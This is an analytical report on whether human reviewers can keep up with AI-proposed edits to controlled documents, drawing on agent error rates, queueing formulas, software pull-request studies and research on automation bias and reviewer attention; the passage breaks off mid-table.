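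Opus 5 failed 83 tasks. In 24 of them it produced no document, which wastes time but leaves the reviewer no error to approve. The other 59 tasks, 9.2% of the total, each produced a document with an error. Park and colleagues classed 23 of these errors as wrong settings, such as the wrong style of footnote number, and 20 as faults in the file's structure. Of the remaining documents, seven lacked an element, four had wrong content, four had the change applied to the wrong object, and one had an unrequested change.

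Those last figures come from a test that was not designed to find altered limits, so they offer little reassurance to a site worried about such changes. Park and colleagues used artificial documents and mostly tested formatting and objects, so a model had little opportunity to reword a warning. Their program also checked for damage only in the properties that each task specified, so it could have missed an unrequested change elsewhere.

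A structural fault can cause errors later, even if the page looks right. For example, an agent might type "1." and "2." in front of two steps instead of creating a numbered list. When somebody inserts a new first step, Word won't renumber the others, and a reference to "step 2" will lead to the wrong action.

Wu and Wu's tasks were closer to document control, because each came with a list of what the agent had to update and what it had to leave alone. An output passed only if it met every requirement. Codex, running a model labelled gpt-6-sol, passed 42 of the 50 easy tasks, 44 of the 70 medium ones and none of the 50 hard ones. The other two agents, WorkBuddy and Doubao, also failed every hard task. Each hard task involved a spreadsheet, a slide deck and a document of roughly 90 pages, plus evidence about who had approved what. All three agents nearly always returned files that opened properly,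 so the fact that a file opens is little evidence that the edit is right.

| Test | System | Failures | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word tasks (Park and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 83 of 642 (12.9%) | No usable document, or any failed check |
| Word tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% of 642 | The same |
| Word tasks | Three people, average | 17.2% of 642 | The same |
| Easy office tasks (Wu and Wu) | Codex | 8 of 50 (16%) | Any missed update or unwanted change |
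| Medium office tasks | Codex | 26 of 70 (37%) | The same |
| Hard office tasks | Codex | 50 of 50 (100%) | The same |

The rates for office tasks probably overstate the number of errors that would matter. Wu and Wu did not compare their automatic checker's verdicts with human judgement, and they found cases where it seemed too strict. It rejected one chart because the agent had entered the exact approved electricity figure instead of a rounded one. All eight of Codex's failures on the easy tasks were the spreadsheets with the hidden worksheet, which may have been harmless. The 50 hard tasks also share only four sets of source files, so they provide far fewer than 50 independent results.

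However, the failures on the hard tasks fit a wider pattern. *DocOps* (2026) also found that agents did substantially worse when a task required them to keep track of earlier steps, follow dependencies between steps and preserve a document's structure. Updating a pressure limit in the procedure, the alarm sheet and the training module requires all three, whereas a correction within one step of a procedure requires little of this.

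None of these rates is the share of wrong edits in a library of operating procedures, so it would be a mistake to use 12.9% or 37% in a staffing plan. A site has to count the errors in its own edits, using reviewers who have enough time to find them. It should count errors in human edits too, because the results for people on the Word tasks suggest that an AI system may make fewer per edit.

A lower error rate can still mean more errors in total. Suppose 5% of the invented site's original 60 monthly edits were wrong, or three a month. If the AI system gets only 1% of its edits wrong, its 1,200 edits a month will contain 12 errors, and the same three reviewers will have to find them.

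## Calculating the review load

Whether the three reviewers can find those 12 errors depends largely on how long they can spend on each edit. A site can work this out from four figures: the number of edits that arrive in a month, the minutes an adequate first review takes, the extra time for edits that come back after correction, and the hours its reviewers have. The first three give the hours of work:

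hours of work = edits × (minutes for first review + share returned × minutes for second review) ÷ 60

Suppose a first review at the invented site takes 50 minutes on average, and reviewers send back one edit in three, which takes them another 30 minutes when it returns. The average edit then needs one hour of review. With 60 edits a month, the reviewers have 60 hours of work and 120 hours to do it in, so utilisation is 50%. With 1,200 edits a month, they have 1,200 hours of work, ten times their capacity. They would have only six minutes for each edit, including any second review.

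### Measuring the four figures

The number of edits depends on what the site counts as one edit. If an AI system submits forty changed sentences together and the site counts them as one edit, the monthly total understates the review work. Counting each change that a reviewer has to judge separately is safer.

A site should use the average review time, not the median, because a few long reviews can take up most of the hours. If nine edits take 20 minutes each and a tenth takes seven hours, the average is one hour but the median is 20 minutes. A site that planned on 20 minutes per edit would allow for only a third of the work. The timings should also come from months when reviewers weren't rushed, because in a busy month they may have much less time to spare than an adequate review takes. If two departments must review the same edit, as can happen at a nuclear plant, the site should count the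 time both spend.

Rework can rise when AI systems do the drafting. Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied software companies before and after the companies adopted AI agents that write code on their own. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports that the share of proposed changes that human reviewers sent back for correction almost doubled after adoption. If the same happened at the invented site, reviewers would return two edits in three, and the average edit would take 70 minutes instead of 60.

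The hours available should exclude holidays, training and other duties. Even when the total is correct, a site can be short of reviewers for a particular subject. If only one of the three reviewers understands the pressure systems, and 50 of the month's 60 edits concern those systems, that reviewer has 50 hours of work and 40 hours to do it in, although utilisation for the whole site is still 50%.

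Some of the work begins only after approval. In *Can Governance-by-Design Make AI Compliant in Pharma?*, Drapeau (2026) writes from more than a decade in drug manufacturing, research and quality systems. He argues that AI may cut the time to draft a procedure from days to minutes, but the draft still waits in the same approval queues. After approval, someone still has to work out which staff need retraining and which related documents have to change. His article is an opinion piece and gives no measured times. If the invented site's reviewers also did this work, and one edit in ten needed an hour of it, 1,200 edits would add 120 hours, which is the site's whole capacity.

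### Why edits wait before the reviewers are full

A site at 90% utilisation has enough reviewer hours for its work, but edits can still wait for days because they arrive unevenly. Reviewers with nothing to read on Monday can't save those hours for Thursday, when eight edits arrive at once. They have to clear the backlog in later spare time, and a site close to capacity has little of it.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for the mean time from an edit's arrival to the end of its review:

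mean time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are in edits per month, so the mean time is in months. At one hour per edit, the invented site's capacity is 120 edits a month. With 60 arrivals a month, the mean time is 1/60 of a month, or half a day in a 30-day month.

| Edits arriving per month | Utilisation | Mean time, including the review | Time to clear ten extra edits |
|---|---|---|---|
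| 60 | 50% | 0.5 days | 5 days |
| 108 | 90% | 2.5 days | 25 days |
| 118 | 98% | 15 days | 5 months |

The last column shows why the wait grows so quickly. If ten extra edits arrive one morning, a site that can review 60 more a month clears them in about five days. A site that can review only two more a month needs five months, and other bursts will probably arrive before then.

Individual edits can take much longer than the mean. Under the same model, if reviewers handle edits in order of arrival, about 6% of edits take more than a week at 108 edits a month, and 63% do at 118. The usual review period at Paducah is five working days, so reviewers at a site with a similar deadline would start missing it regularly well before the work filled their available hours.

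At 1,200 edits a month, the formula gives no usable answer because the queue never stops growing. The reviewers finish 120 edits in the first month and leave 1,080 unreviewed. After a year, 12,960 edits are waiting, which is nine years of work at that rate. Many would be useless by then because someone would have revised the procedures they were written for.

The formula assumes that all edits wait in one queue and that any reviewer can take any edit. It also assumes that edits arrive at random, independently of one another, at a steady average rate, and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Finally, it treats the three reviewers as one person working three times as fast. A fuller version with three separate reviewers gives mean times of 0.9, 2.8 and 15.3 days, so this simplification matters mainly when the site isn't busy.

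The assumption that AI drafting is most likely to break is that edits arrive at random, because one instruction for the whole library can produce hundreds of edits in an afternoon. If all 60 of the month's edits arrived on the first day, the mean time from arrival to completed review would be 7.6 days, although utilisation would still be 50%. Spreading the same edits over the month would bring the mean back to half a day or less without adding reviewer hours.

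More uniform review times would help too. If every review took exactly one hour, the mean time at 118 edits would fall from 15 days to 7.6. But AI-proposed edits range from a corrected job title to a new pressure limit, so review times in a mixed queue are unlikely to be close to uniform.

### Waiting times at software companies

Software companies are a good place to look for this effect because their tools record when a developer proposes a change and when someone approves it. A developer usually submits the change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the main program.

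Chen and Stratton updated their working paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, on 14 November 2026. This version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the economists could separate the effect of adoption from changes that affected every firm. After firms adopted AI agents, the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer to begin grew by 59.9%, and the review itself took 58.5% longer.

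The formula gives almost the same result for the invented site. If its arrivals rose by 35.7% from 60 a month, its mean time would rise by 56%. The close match is partly luck, because it depends on starting at 50% utilisation and the real firms were also changing in other ways. They moved people from writing code to reviewing it, and the wait still grew, even though Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose by 43.4%, more than the rise in pull requests.

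Adding reviewers may also help less than expected from their hours alone. In 82.8% of the reviews that Chen and Stratton examined, the reviewer already knew the part of the code under review. A plant has the same difficulty if few people know a given system, because a new reviewer is available immediately but may take months to learn the system.

The extra pull requests produced much less extra finished work. Resolved issues, the tasks a team marks as done, rose by 13.7%, which Chen and Stratton call a borderline result. Their October version found no statistically significant increase. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that in the October version, pull requests rose by 23% and the average review process lengthened from 7.03 to 10.48 days. The earlier data ended in March 2026, so the two versions cover different periods as well as different sets of firms.

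Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that large gains in coding carried over only partly to the software that was released and used. In four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not. They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks in the steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort in those steps, so increasing AI output has little effect without more of that effort.

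Other data conflict on whether AI-written changes wait longer than human ones. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports that in the software company LinearB's analysis of 2.7 million pull requests at 253 organisations, changes written by AI agents waited more than five times as long for review as human ones. LinearB sells a product meant to relieve this problem. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five of the agents it studied merged faster on average than human ones, possibly because they were narrower in scope.

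Both findings could be true, because merge time covers only accepted changes. LinearB found that even in the best-performing organisations, 79% of agents' changes merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of human ones. Reviewers may accept the small, clear changes quickly and leave the rest. At a plant, the average approval time would then look acceptable while difficult edits sat in the queue, so a site should also record the age of the edits still waiting.

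All of these researchers studied software. Operating procedures and regulations require a different number of approvers and lack automatic tests, so a site can expect the same pattern but shouldn't assume the same percentages.

### Escaped errors when the hours stay fixed

Instead of letting edits wait, the invented site could keep up by spending less time on each one. The queue would disappear, but more errors would get through:

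escaped errors = edits × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

To use the formula, the site needs an error rate and a detection rate. Suppose that 2% of edits are wrong, and that a review lasting t minutes has this detection rate:

detection rate = 1 − e^(−t/30)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Under this curve, reviewers find about 63% of the errors in the first 30 minutes, then 63% of the remaining errors in the next 30, and so on. They find 18% of all errors in six minutes and 86% in an hour.

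| Edits per month | Minutes for each | Wrong edits | Detection rate | Escaped errors per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 1.2 | 86% | 0.16 |
| 120 | 60 | 2.4 | 86% | 0.32 |
| 240 | 30 | 4.8 | 63% | 1.8 |
| 600 | 12 | 12 | 33% | 8.0 |
| 1,200 | 6 | 24 | 18% | 19.6 |

At 60 edits a month, one error gets past review about every six months, while at 1,200 edits a month, one gets past on most days. This 20-fold increase in volume produces about 120 times as many missed errors because there are 20 times as many wrong edits and reviewers are about six times as likely to miss each one.

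Escapes start rising faster than volume well before 1,200 edits a month. Up to 120, the site can give each edit its full hour of review, so escapes rise in proportion to volume. Doubling the volume to 240 cuts the review to half an hour per edit and multiplies escapes by more than five.

This comparison assumes that at 60 edits the reviewers spend one hour on each and use only half of their 120 hours. If they spent two hours on each edit and used all 120, they would miss only 0.02 errors a month, and the increase in missed errors at 1,200 edits would be nearly 900-fold.

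A more accurate AI system would help, but it would have to be far more accurate to make up for six-minute reviews. If 1% of its edits were wrong, instead of the 2% in the example, about 9.8 errors a month would still escape. To bring escapes back to 0.16 a month, the system could make only one wrong edit in about 6,000.

### How much depends on the curve

The detection curve is an assumption, chosen because it is simple and because reviewers find fewer errors with each extra minute. A real reviewer might notice a changed number in seconds but never notice a missing gas test. The next table keeps the 2% error rate and compares one-hour reviews of 60 edits with six-minute reviews of 1,200 edits under other assumptions about detection.

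| Assumption about detection | Escapes at 60 edits | Escapes at 1,200 edits | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find 63% of remaining errors every 30 minutes, as above | 0.16 | 19.6 | 121 times |
| They find 63% every 10 minutes | 0.003 | 13.2 | About 4,400 times |
| They find 63% every 60 minutes | 0.44 | 21.7 | 49 times |
| As in the first row, but no amount of reading reveals one error in five | 0.37 | 20.5 | 55 times |
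| The detection rate is 86% however short the review | 0.16 | 3.2 | 20 times |

The multiple ranges from 20 to several thousand because it is very sensitive to the tiny number of escapes at the start, so "120 times" is too unstable to quote as a finding. The number of escapes at 1,200 edits varies less. In the first four rows, between 13 and 22 of the 24 wrong edits get through each month.

The last row is the best case for quick reviews. Six minutes may be plenty for an edit that changes one job title, and if most errors were visible at a glance, reviewers reading faster would still catch nearly the same share. But the site would have 20 times as many escapes as before, because it would have 20 times as many wrong edits.

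### One company that doubled its output

Companies under this pressure can let changes wait, add reviewers, review less thoroughly, or let some changes through with no human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that did some of each. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

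The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they estimated the gain from AI at about 1.5 times.

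Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. If the shares and the volumes refer to the same months, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. A drug plant couldn't relieve its reviewers by letting some changes skip human review, because its quality unit has to review every change to a production procedure.

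The remaining human reviews also became less detailed. The share of pull requests that received a human review with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading, so these figures are only indirect evidence that reviewers paid less attention.

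The available signs don't show the increase in bad changes in the finished software that the escaped-error formula predicts. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality here anyway, because the company had changed its approval process.

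The share of changes that were reverted stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or the AI-written changes may have contained fewer errors to begin with. But a change is reverted only after someone notices a problem, and the researchers warn that their measures miss defects and outages. This weakness is worse for controlled documents, because a program runs soon after release and may fail visibly, whereas a wrong limit in an emergency procedure can go unnoticed until there is an emergency.

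It's unclear how typical this company is. Woodruff had claimed that most teams respond to large volumes of AI-written code by approving it with little scrutiny, but he withdrew the claim after reading Chen and Stratton. At the 655 firms they studied, comments per pull request rose by 38.6%, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. He still suspects that firms that pay for analytics software are more disciplined than most, and he notes that the paper has no data on outages.

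*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI use, and this share held steady. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Human comments per thousand lines of code declined, which may mean that reviewers became less attentive.

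Unlike many companies, the one that He and colleagues studied had a public target for merged changes, which gave everyone a reason to approve them. A plant manager who set a monthly target for approved AI-proposed edits would create the same pressure, and a drop in review quality would not show in the monthly total.

### Replacing the assumed figures

The site can replace the 2% error rate with one measured from its own edits, but it needs a large random sample. If 2% of edits are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no errors, and a manager could wrongly conclude that the system makes none.

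To replace the detection curve, the site has to measure how many errors its own reviewers find at several review lengths, such as six minutes, 15 minutes and an hour, which it can do by seeding errors. It should keep separate results for changed values, dropped steps and contradictions with other documents, because an average could hide a kind of error that reviewers almost never catch. The site can then check the one-hour figure for an adequate review. If reviewers find hardly any more errors in an hour than in 30 minutes, the site can halve the time it allows for each review and double its capacity.

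These tests should take place during normal work, because a reviewer's attention may decline over the day. The formula assumes that six minutes of review are as useful on the sixtieth edit as on the first.

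## What happens to reviewers' attention as changes multiply

Reviewers detect errors less consistently than the escaped-error formula assumes. Their detection rate can fall because they read faster, rarely encounter errors, have been reading for hours, or trust the system that wrote the edit. Researchers have mostly studied these causes one at a time, and often with people looking at images rather than text.

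### Reading faster

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, compared inspection rate, the amount of material a reviewer covers in an hour, with the share of defects found. They studied two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Developers found a smaller share of defects in faster reviews, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in ability. Those who kept to 200 lines an hour or fewer found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code.

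At that pace, a reviewer covers 20 lines in six minutes. That is enough time to read one changed sentence, but it leaves little time to open the alarm sheet and the training module that depend on it. The developers in the study had written the programs themselves and still missed many of the defects. A reviewer of an AI-proposed edit may be seeing the content for the first time.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how checking effort affected an AI reviewer, a Claude model looking for errors that researchers had planted in AI drafts. The model caught the error in 32% of drafts with one lookup, 48% with three, and 100% with nine. The first lookup added 32 percentage points, while each later one added only eight or nine on average. This is consistent with the assumption that reviewers find the most errors in the first minutes of a review, but there were only 25 drafts at each level, and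 a person reviewing a redline may behave differently from a model.

Most of the evidence on people reading text is about comprehension. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the research on speed reading and found a trade-off between speed and accuracy, though skimming can still give a reader the gist. The gist of the valve edit, that the operator closes V-12 when the tank reaches a certain pressure, is correct, so a reviewer who skims it will probably approve it. This research supports the direction of the detection curve but can't be used to estimate its numbers, because the readers weren't looking for wrong values.

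### Rarely meeting an error

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers whether a picture crowded with objects contained a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

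Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "no" key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, they let volunteers correct their previous answer, and rarity made little difference. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) tried the same remedy with simulated luggage X-rays, which are harder to search, and people kept missing the rare targets. Slips may explain the effect in easy searches, but apparently not in difficult ones.

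Tests in medicine gave mixed results. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a clinic's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a batch where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. But Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the share of abnormal chest X-rays between 2% and 28% in a laboratory and found no significant effect on accuracy. The setting may explain the difference, since the radiologists in the clinic didn't know which cases belonged to the experiment.

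Sawyer and Hancock (2018) studied a task closer to reviewing text in *Hacking the Human*. Volunteers handled simulated office email in which 1%, 5% or 20% of messages were attacks. They were worst at spotting attacks at the 1% rate. Judging whether a message is honest is still a different task from checking a pressure limit against a tank rating.

Expecting few errors may be enough to reduce checking. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer read 40 drafts under two descriptions. When the researchers told the model that the error rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft than under the other description. The true rate was 30%. If people respond similarly, a site that tells its reviewers a vendor's accuracy claim may make them check less.

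Higher volume doesn't by itself make errors rarer. If 2% of edits are wrong, a reviewer sees one wrong edit in fifty whether there are 60 edits a month or 1,200. Errors become rarer when the drafting improves, but reviewers may then miss a larger share of them. If Wolfe's figures applied to edits, reviewers would miss 1.6 errors per 100 edits from a system with a 10% error rate, and 0.3 from one with a 1% error rate. The second system would still be safer per edit, but cutting errors by a factor of ten would cut missed errors by a factor of only about five.

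### Reading for hours

Vigilance decrement is the decline in detection during a long watch. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. The miss rate then rose only slightly, to about 28% in the last half hour of the two-hour session.

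In a much larger trial under ordinary working conditions, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) studied breast screening for about 1.2 million women in England, where two people read each mammogram. In half of the batches, the second reader took the mammograms in a different order from the first, so that they wouldn't both be tired when they read the same woman's mammogram. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of the women in those batches and 0.87% of the others. Either the readers' attention didn't decline much, or changing the order didn't make up for the decline.

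Neither study involved text, and document reviewers, unlike people watching a dial, set their own pace and can take breaks, so it would be rash to predict the same 10-point decline for them. But a reviewer who spends six minutes on each edit gets through 40 in four hours, and the mammography trial doesn't show that the fortieth gets as much care as the first. A site can check for a decline by comparing the share of edits that reviewers send back in each hour of a session. This works only if reviewers take edits in random order, because saving the easy ones for the end would lower that share even if their attention stayed the same.

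### Trusting the system that wrote the edit

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it, or despite evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice although they have information that contradicts it. A reviewer makes this error if they approve the 20 bar limit with the tank's 6 bar rating in front of them. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. An example is a reviewer who never asks about a missing gas test because the AI system raised no concern.

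*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found large effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
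| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group got most of these mammograms wrong. The drop in accuracy is measured against readings with correct suggestions, not unaided readings, so some of it is the loss of useful help. The radiologists also had to make a difficult visual judgement, whereas a document reviewer can often settle a doubtful figure by looking it up.

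Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases along with a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors' diagnostic accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, although all 44 had been trained to use AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also used written cases, with radiology residents, and found that more advanced training gave strong protection. It included only about 20 residents, so the size of that benefit is very uncertain.

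Dell'Acqua (2022) found signs that people scrutinize a better AI system less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 recruiters assessed job applications with AI help, and those given a higher-quality AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those given a poorer one. If reviewers react the same way, they will catch a smaller share of errors as the drafting improves, in addition to any effect of errors being rare.

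People also defer more to AI when its answers are harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Reviewers may therefore defer too much on edits whose correctness depends on another document. The same review reports that the AI's explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, so attaching reasons to each edit may not make the review safer.

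*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some evidence on the other side. It reports a trial in real clinics, in which some doctors saw patients who had first used a chatbot. These doctors' notes were indistinguishable from those of doctors without it, which suggests they had not simply copied its assessments. But the researchers didn't plant errors, and doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result as doctors who checked it.

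Approvers of controlled documents also sign their names, which may help them stay attentive. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a 1996 finding by Mosier and colleagues that people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and showed less automation bias. It is unclear how much of this effect remains by an approver's four-hundredth signature of the month.

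### Errors planted in AI drafts

In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues report an experiment that resembles document review quite closely. Twenty practising primary-care doctors answered 18 simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Depending on the draft, between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty text unchanged.

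Qualified people had to approve fluent text before it took effect, as in a controlled process. If the invented site's reviewers also missed two-thirds of errors, they would approve 16 of its 24 wrong edits each month. The assumed detection curve gives the same miss rate for a 12-minute review.

The figure could be too low or too high for a real site. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, and the prevalence effect suggests that reviewers would miss a larger share of the errors if only 2% were faulty. But the doctors knew that no real patient would read their replies, and they didn't have a redline. A reviewer comparing "2.0 bar" with "20 bar" can see that something changed, while the doctors had to notice that a new sentence was wrong.

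People also miss planted errors in human writing. Schroter and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into a research paper and sent it to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The reviewers found 2.58 on average, so they missed 71%. They did only a little better on two later papers, even after training. The tasks are too different to compare this percentage directly with the two-thirds figure. To measure the effect of AI authorship, researchers would have to give reviewers the same faulty draft and tell half of them that a colleague wrote it.

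Live trials give a more favourable picture of the doctors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending. The contrast with the 35% to 45% sent untouched may be because clinicians in a pilot could ignore drafts they disliked. Editing is weak evidence of checking, though. A doctor can shorten a reply and add a greeting while leaving the wrong dose in place, just as a reviewer can fix a comma in the valve edit without checking its substance.

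Human review works much better in some settings. *For the record* reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in medical notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. At the higher rate, reviewers would find errors often, which should keep them looking. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

Errors can be much rarer in summaries written by language models. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites rates of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions in clinical documentation. It also lists errors that qualified people missed. In one court case, a filing cited decisions that didn't exist. Neither the lawyer nor the trial judge noticed, and the court relied on those decisions in an order that an appeal court later vacated. Reviewers for leading conferences accepted papers with fabricated references. These cases show that professionals can miss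 errors that a single search would expose, but they don't give a detection rate, because nobody counted the errors that lawyers and reviewers caught.

### Comments on software changes

Software projects leave public records of review, so researchers can look for signs of declining attention outside the laboratory. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield counted the comments that human reviewers attached to particular lines of code. By June 2026, changes with traceable AI use received comments at 36% of the early-2024 rate per thousand changed lines, and other changes at 46%. The baseline is the same for both percentages, and the researchers' methods detected no AI-written changes in that period.

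The last two rows of this table come from dividing the study's totals.

| | Early 2024, no AI detected | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that a person reviewed | 77–78% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per thousand changed lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average changed lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

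Comments per change fell by only about a quarter, so most of the decline in comments per line came from changes getting larger. At 200 lines an hour, the average change without detected AI use would have taken almost two hours to review in early 2024 and three hours in June 2026. It seems unlikely that reviewers spent the extra hour. But the line counts include automatically generated files, which few people would ever read, so the per-line rate may exaggerate how much reviewers now skip.

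Fewer comments on larger changes could still mean less careful review. A change in the mix of projects doesn't explain the decline, because comments per line also fell in the 332 repositories that were active throughout, to the same 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 52% for changes without detected AI use. Many AI tools leave no trace, so the second group contains an unknown amount of AI-written code.

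The gap in review rates between the two groups is weaker evidence, because it disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the results by contributor. With that weighting, both rates for June 2026 were 78%.

The steady rate of nearly 80% also leaves out the 42 busiest accounts, which the researchers treated separately because each had merged at least 300 changes in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026. With these accounts included, the share of all merged changes that a person reviewed fell from 76% to 68%. The researchers did not check how much of this work AI had written. In the repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of the busy accounts' changes in June 2026. Even so, an organisation that reported only its typical contributors would miss the accounts whose changes people reviewed least often.

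### Who reviews the AI-written changes

A low rate of human review can also reflect the project rather than the use of AI. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public repositories. They found no recorded review for 61%, and human participation in the review of only 16%. But in repositories that had pull requests from both AI agents and people, human reviewers took part in 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

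Duma and colleagues found that 26% of human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. An instruction may follow a careful reading, but a site that counts every human comment as a sign of scrutiny could overstate how closely people review changes. The remaining comments include brief ones like "thanks" and "looks good to me". The study counts silent approvals as no review and doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. Duma and colleagues warn against treating their results as proof of reduced oversight.

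Reviewers describe more work and more suspicion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% had seen more pull requests needing review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Of the 200 who described how their habits had changed, 62.5% said they now check more actively, for example by running the code themselves. Another common response was to limit the work by asking for smaller changes or pausing review until the author supplied basic evidence. Only 9% mentioned using AI tools to review or sort changes before a person did.

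The respondents also said they trust AI authors less than human ones. The largest gap was for changes described as reorganising code without altering what it does, which is similar to describing a document edit as merely editorial. If such a change passed its automatic tests, 52.3% would probably accept it from a person without further explanation, but only 19.7% would from an AI system. Even for documentation updates, the share fell from 85.4% to 66.9%. Rahman and colleagues treat these gaps as upper limits, because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently.

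This is the opposite of automation bias, at least by people's own account. The researchers found many respondents through their posted review comments, so people who approve changes silently were probably underrepresented. People can also easily describe careful habits in a questionnaire and drop them when they're busy. The survey is good evidence that reviewers feel the load and know about the risk, but the experiments with planted errors are better evidence of what people catch.

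### Inattention or efficiency

A fall in comments can be harmless, because the number of errors reviewers report depends on two things:

errors reported = edits × error rate × detection rate

When reviewers report fewer errors, the edits may have improved or the reviewers may be missing more, and the count alone doesn't show which. Suppose reviewers used to report eight errors per 100 edits and now report four. If ten of the edits used to be wrong, reviewers caught 80% of the errors and missed two. If better drafting has reduced the number of wrong edits to five, reviewers still catch 80% and miss one. If ten are still wrong, reviewers now catch only 40% and miss six.

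AI pre-review also makes it harder to judge reviewers' attention from their comments or detection rates. If a program or a second AI model catches the obvious errors before a person opens the edit, the person should leave fewer comments even when reading closely. The remaining errors may be harder to find, so the person's detection rate could also fall without any loss of effort.

Each explanation predicts something else that a site can observe.

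| Reason for fewer comments | What the site should also find |
|---|---|
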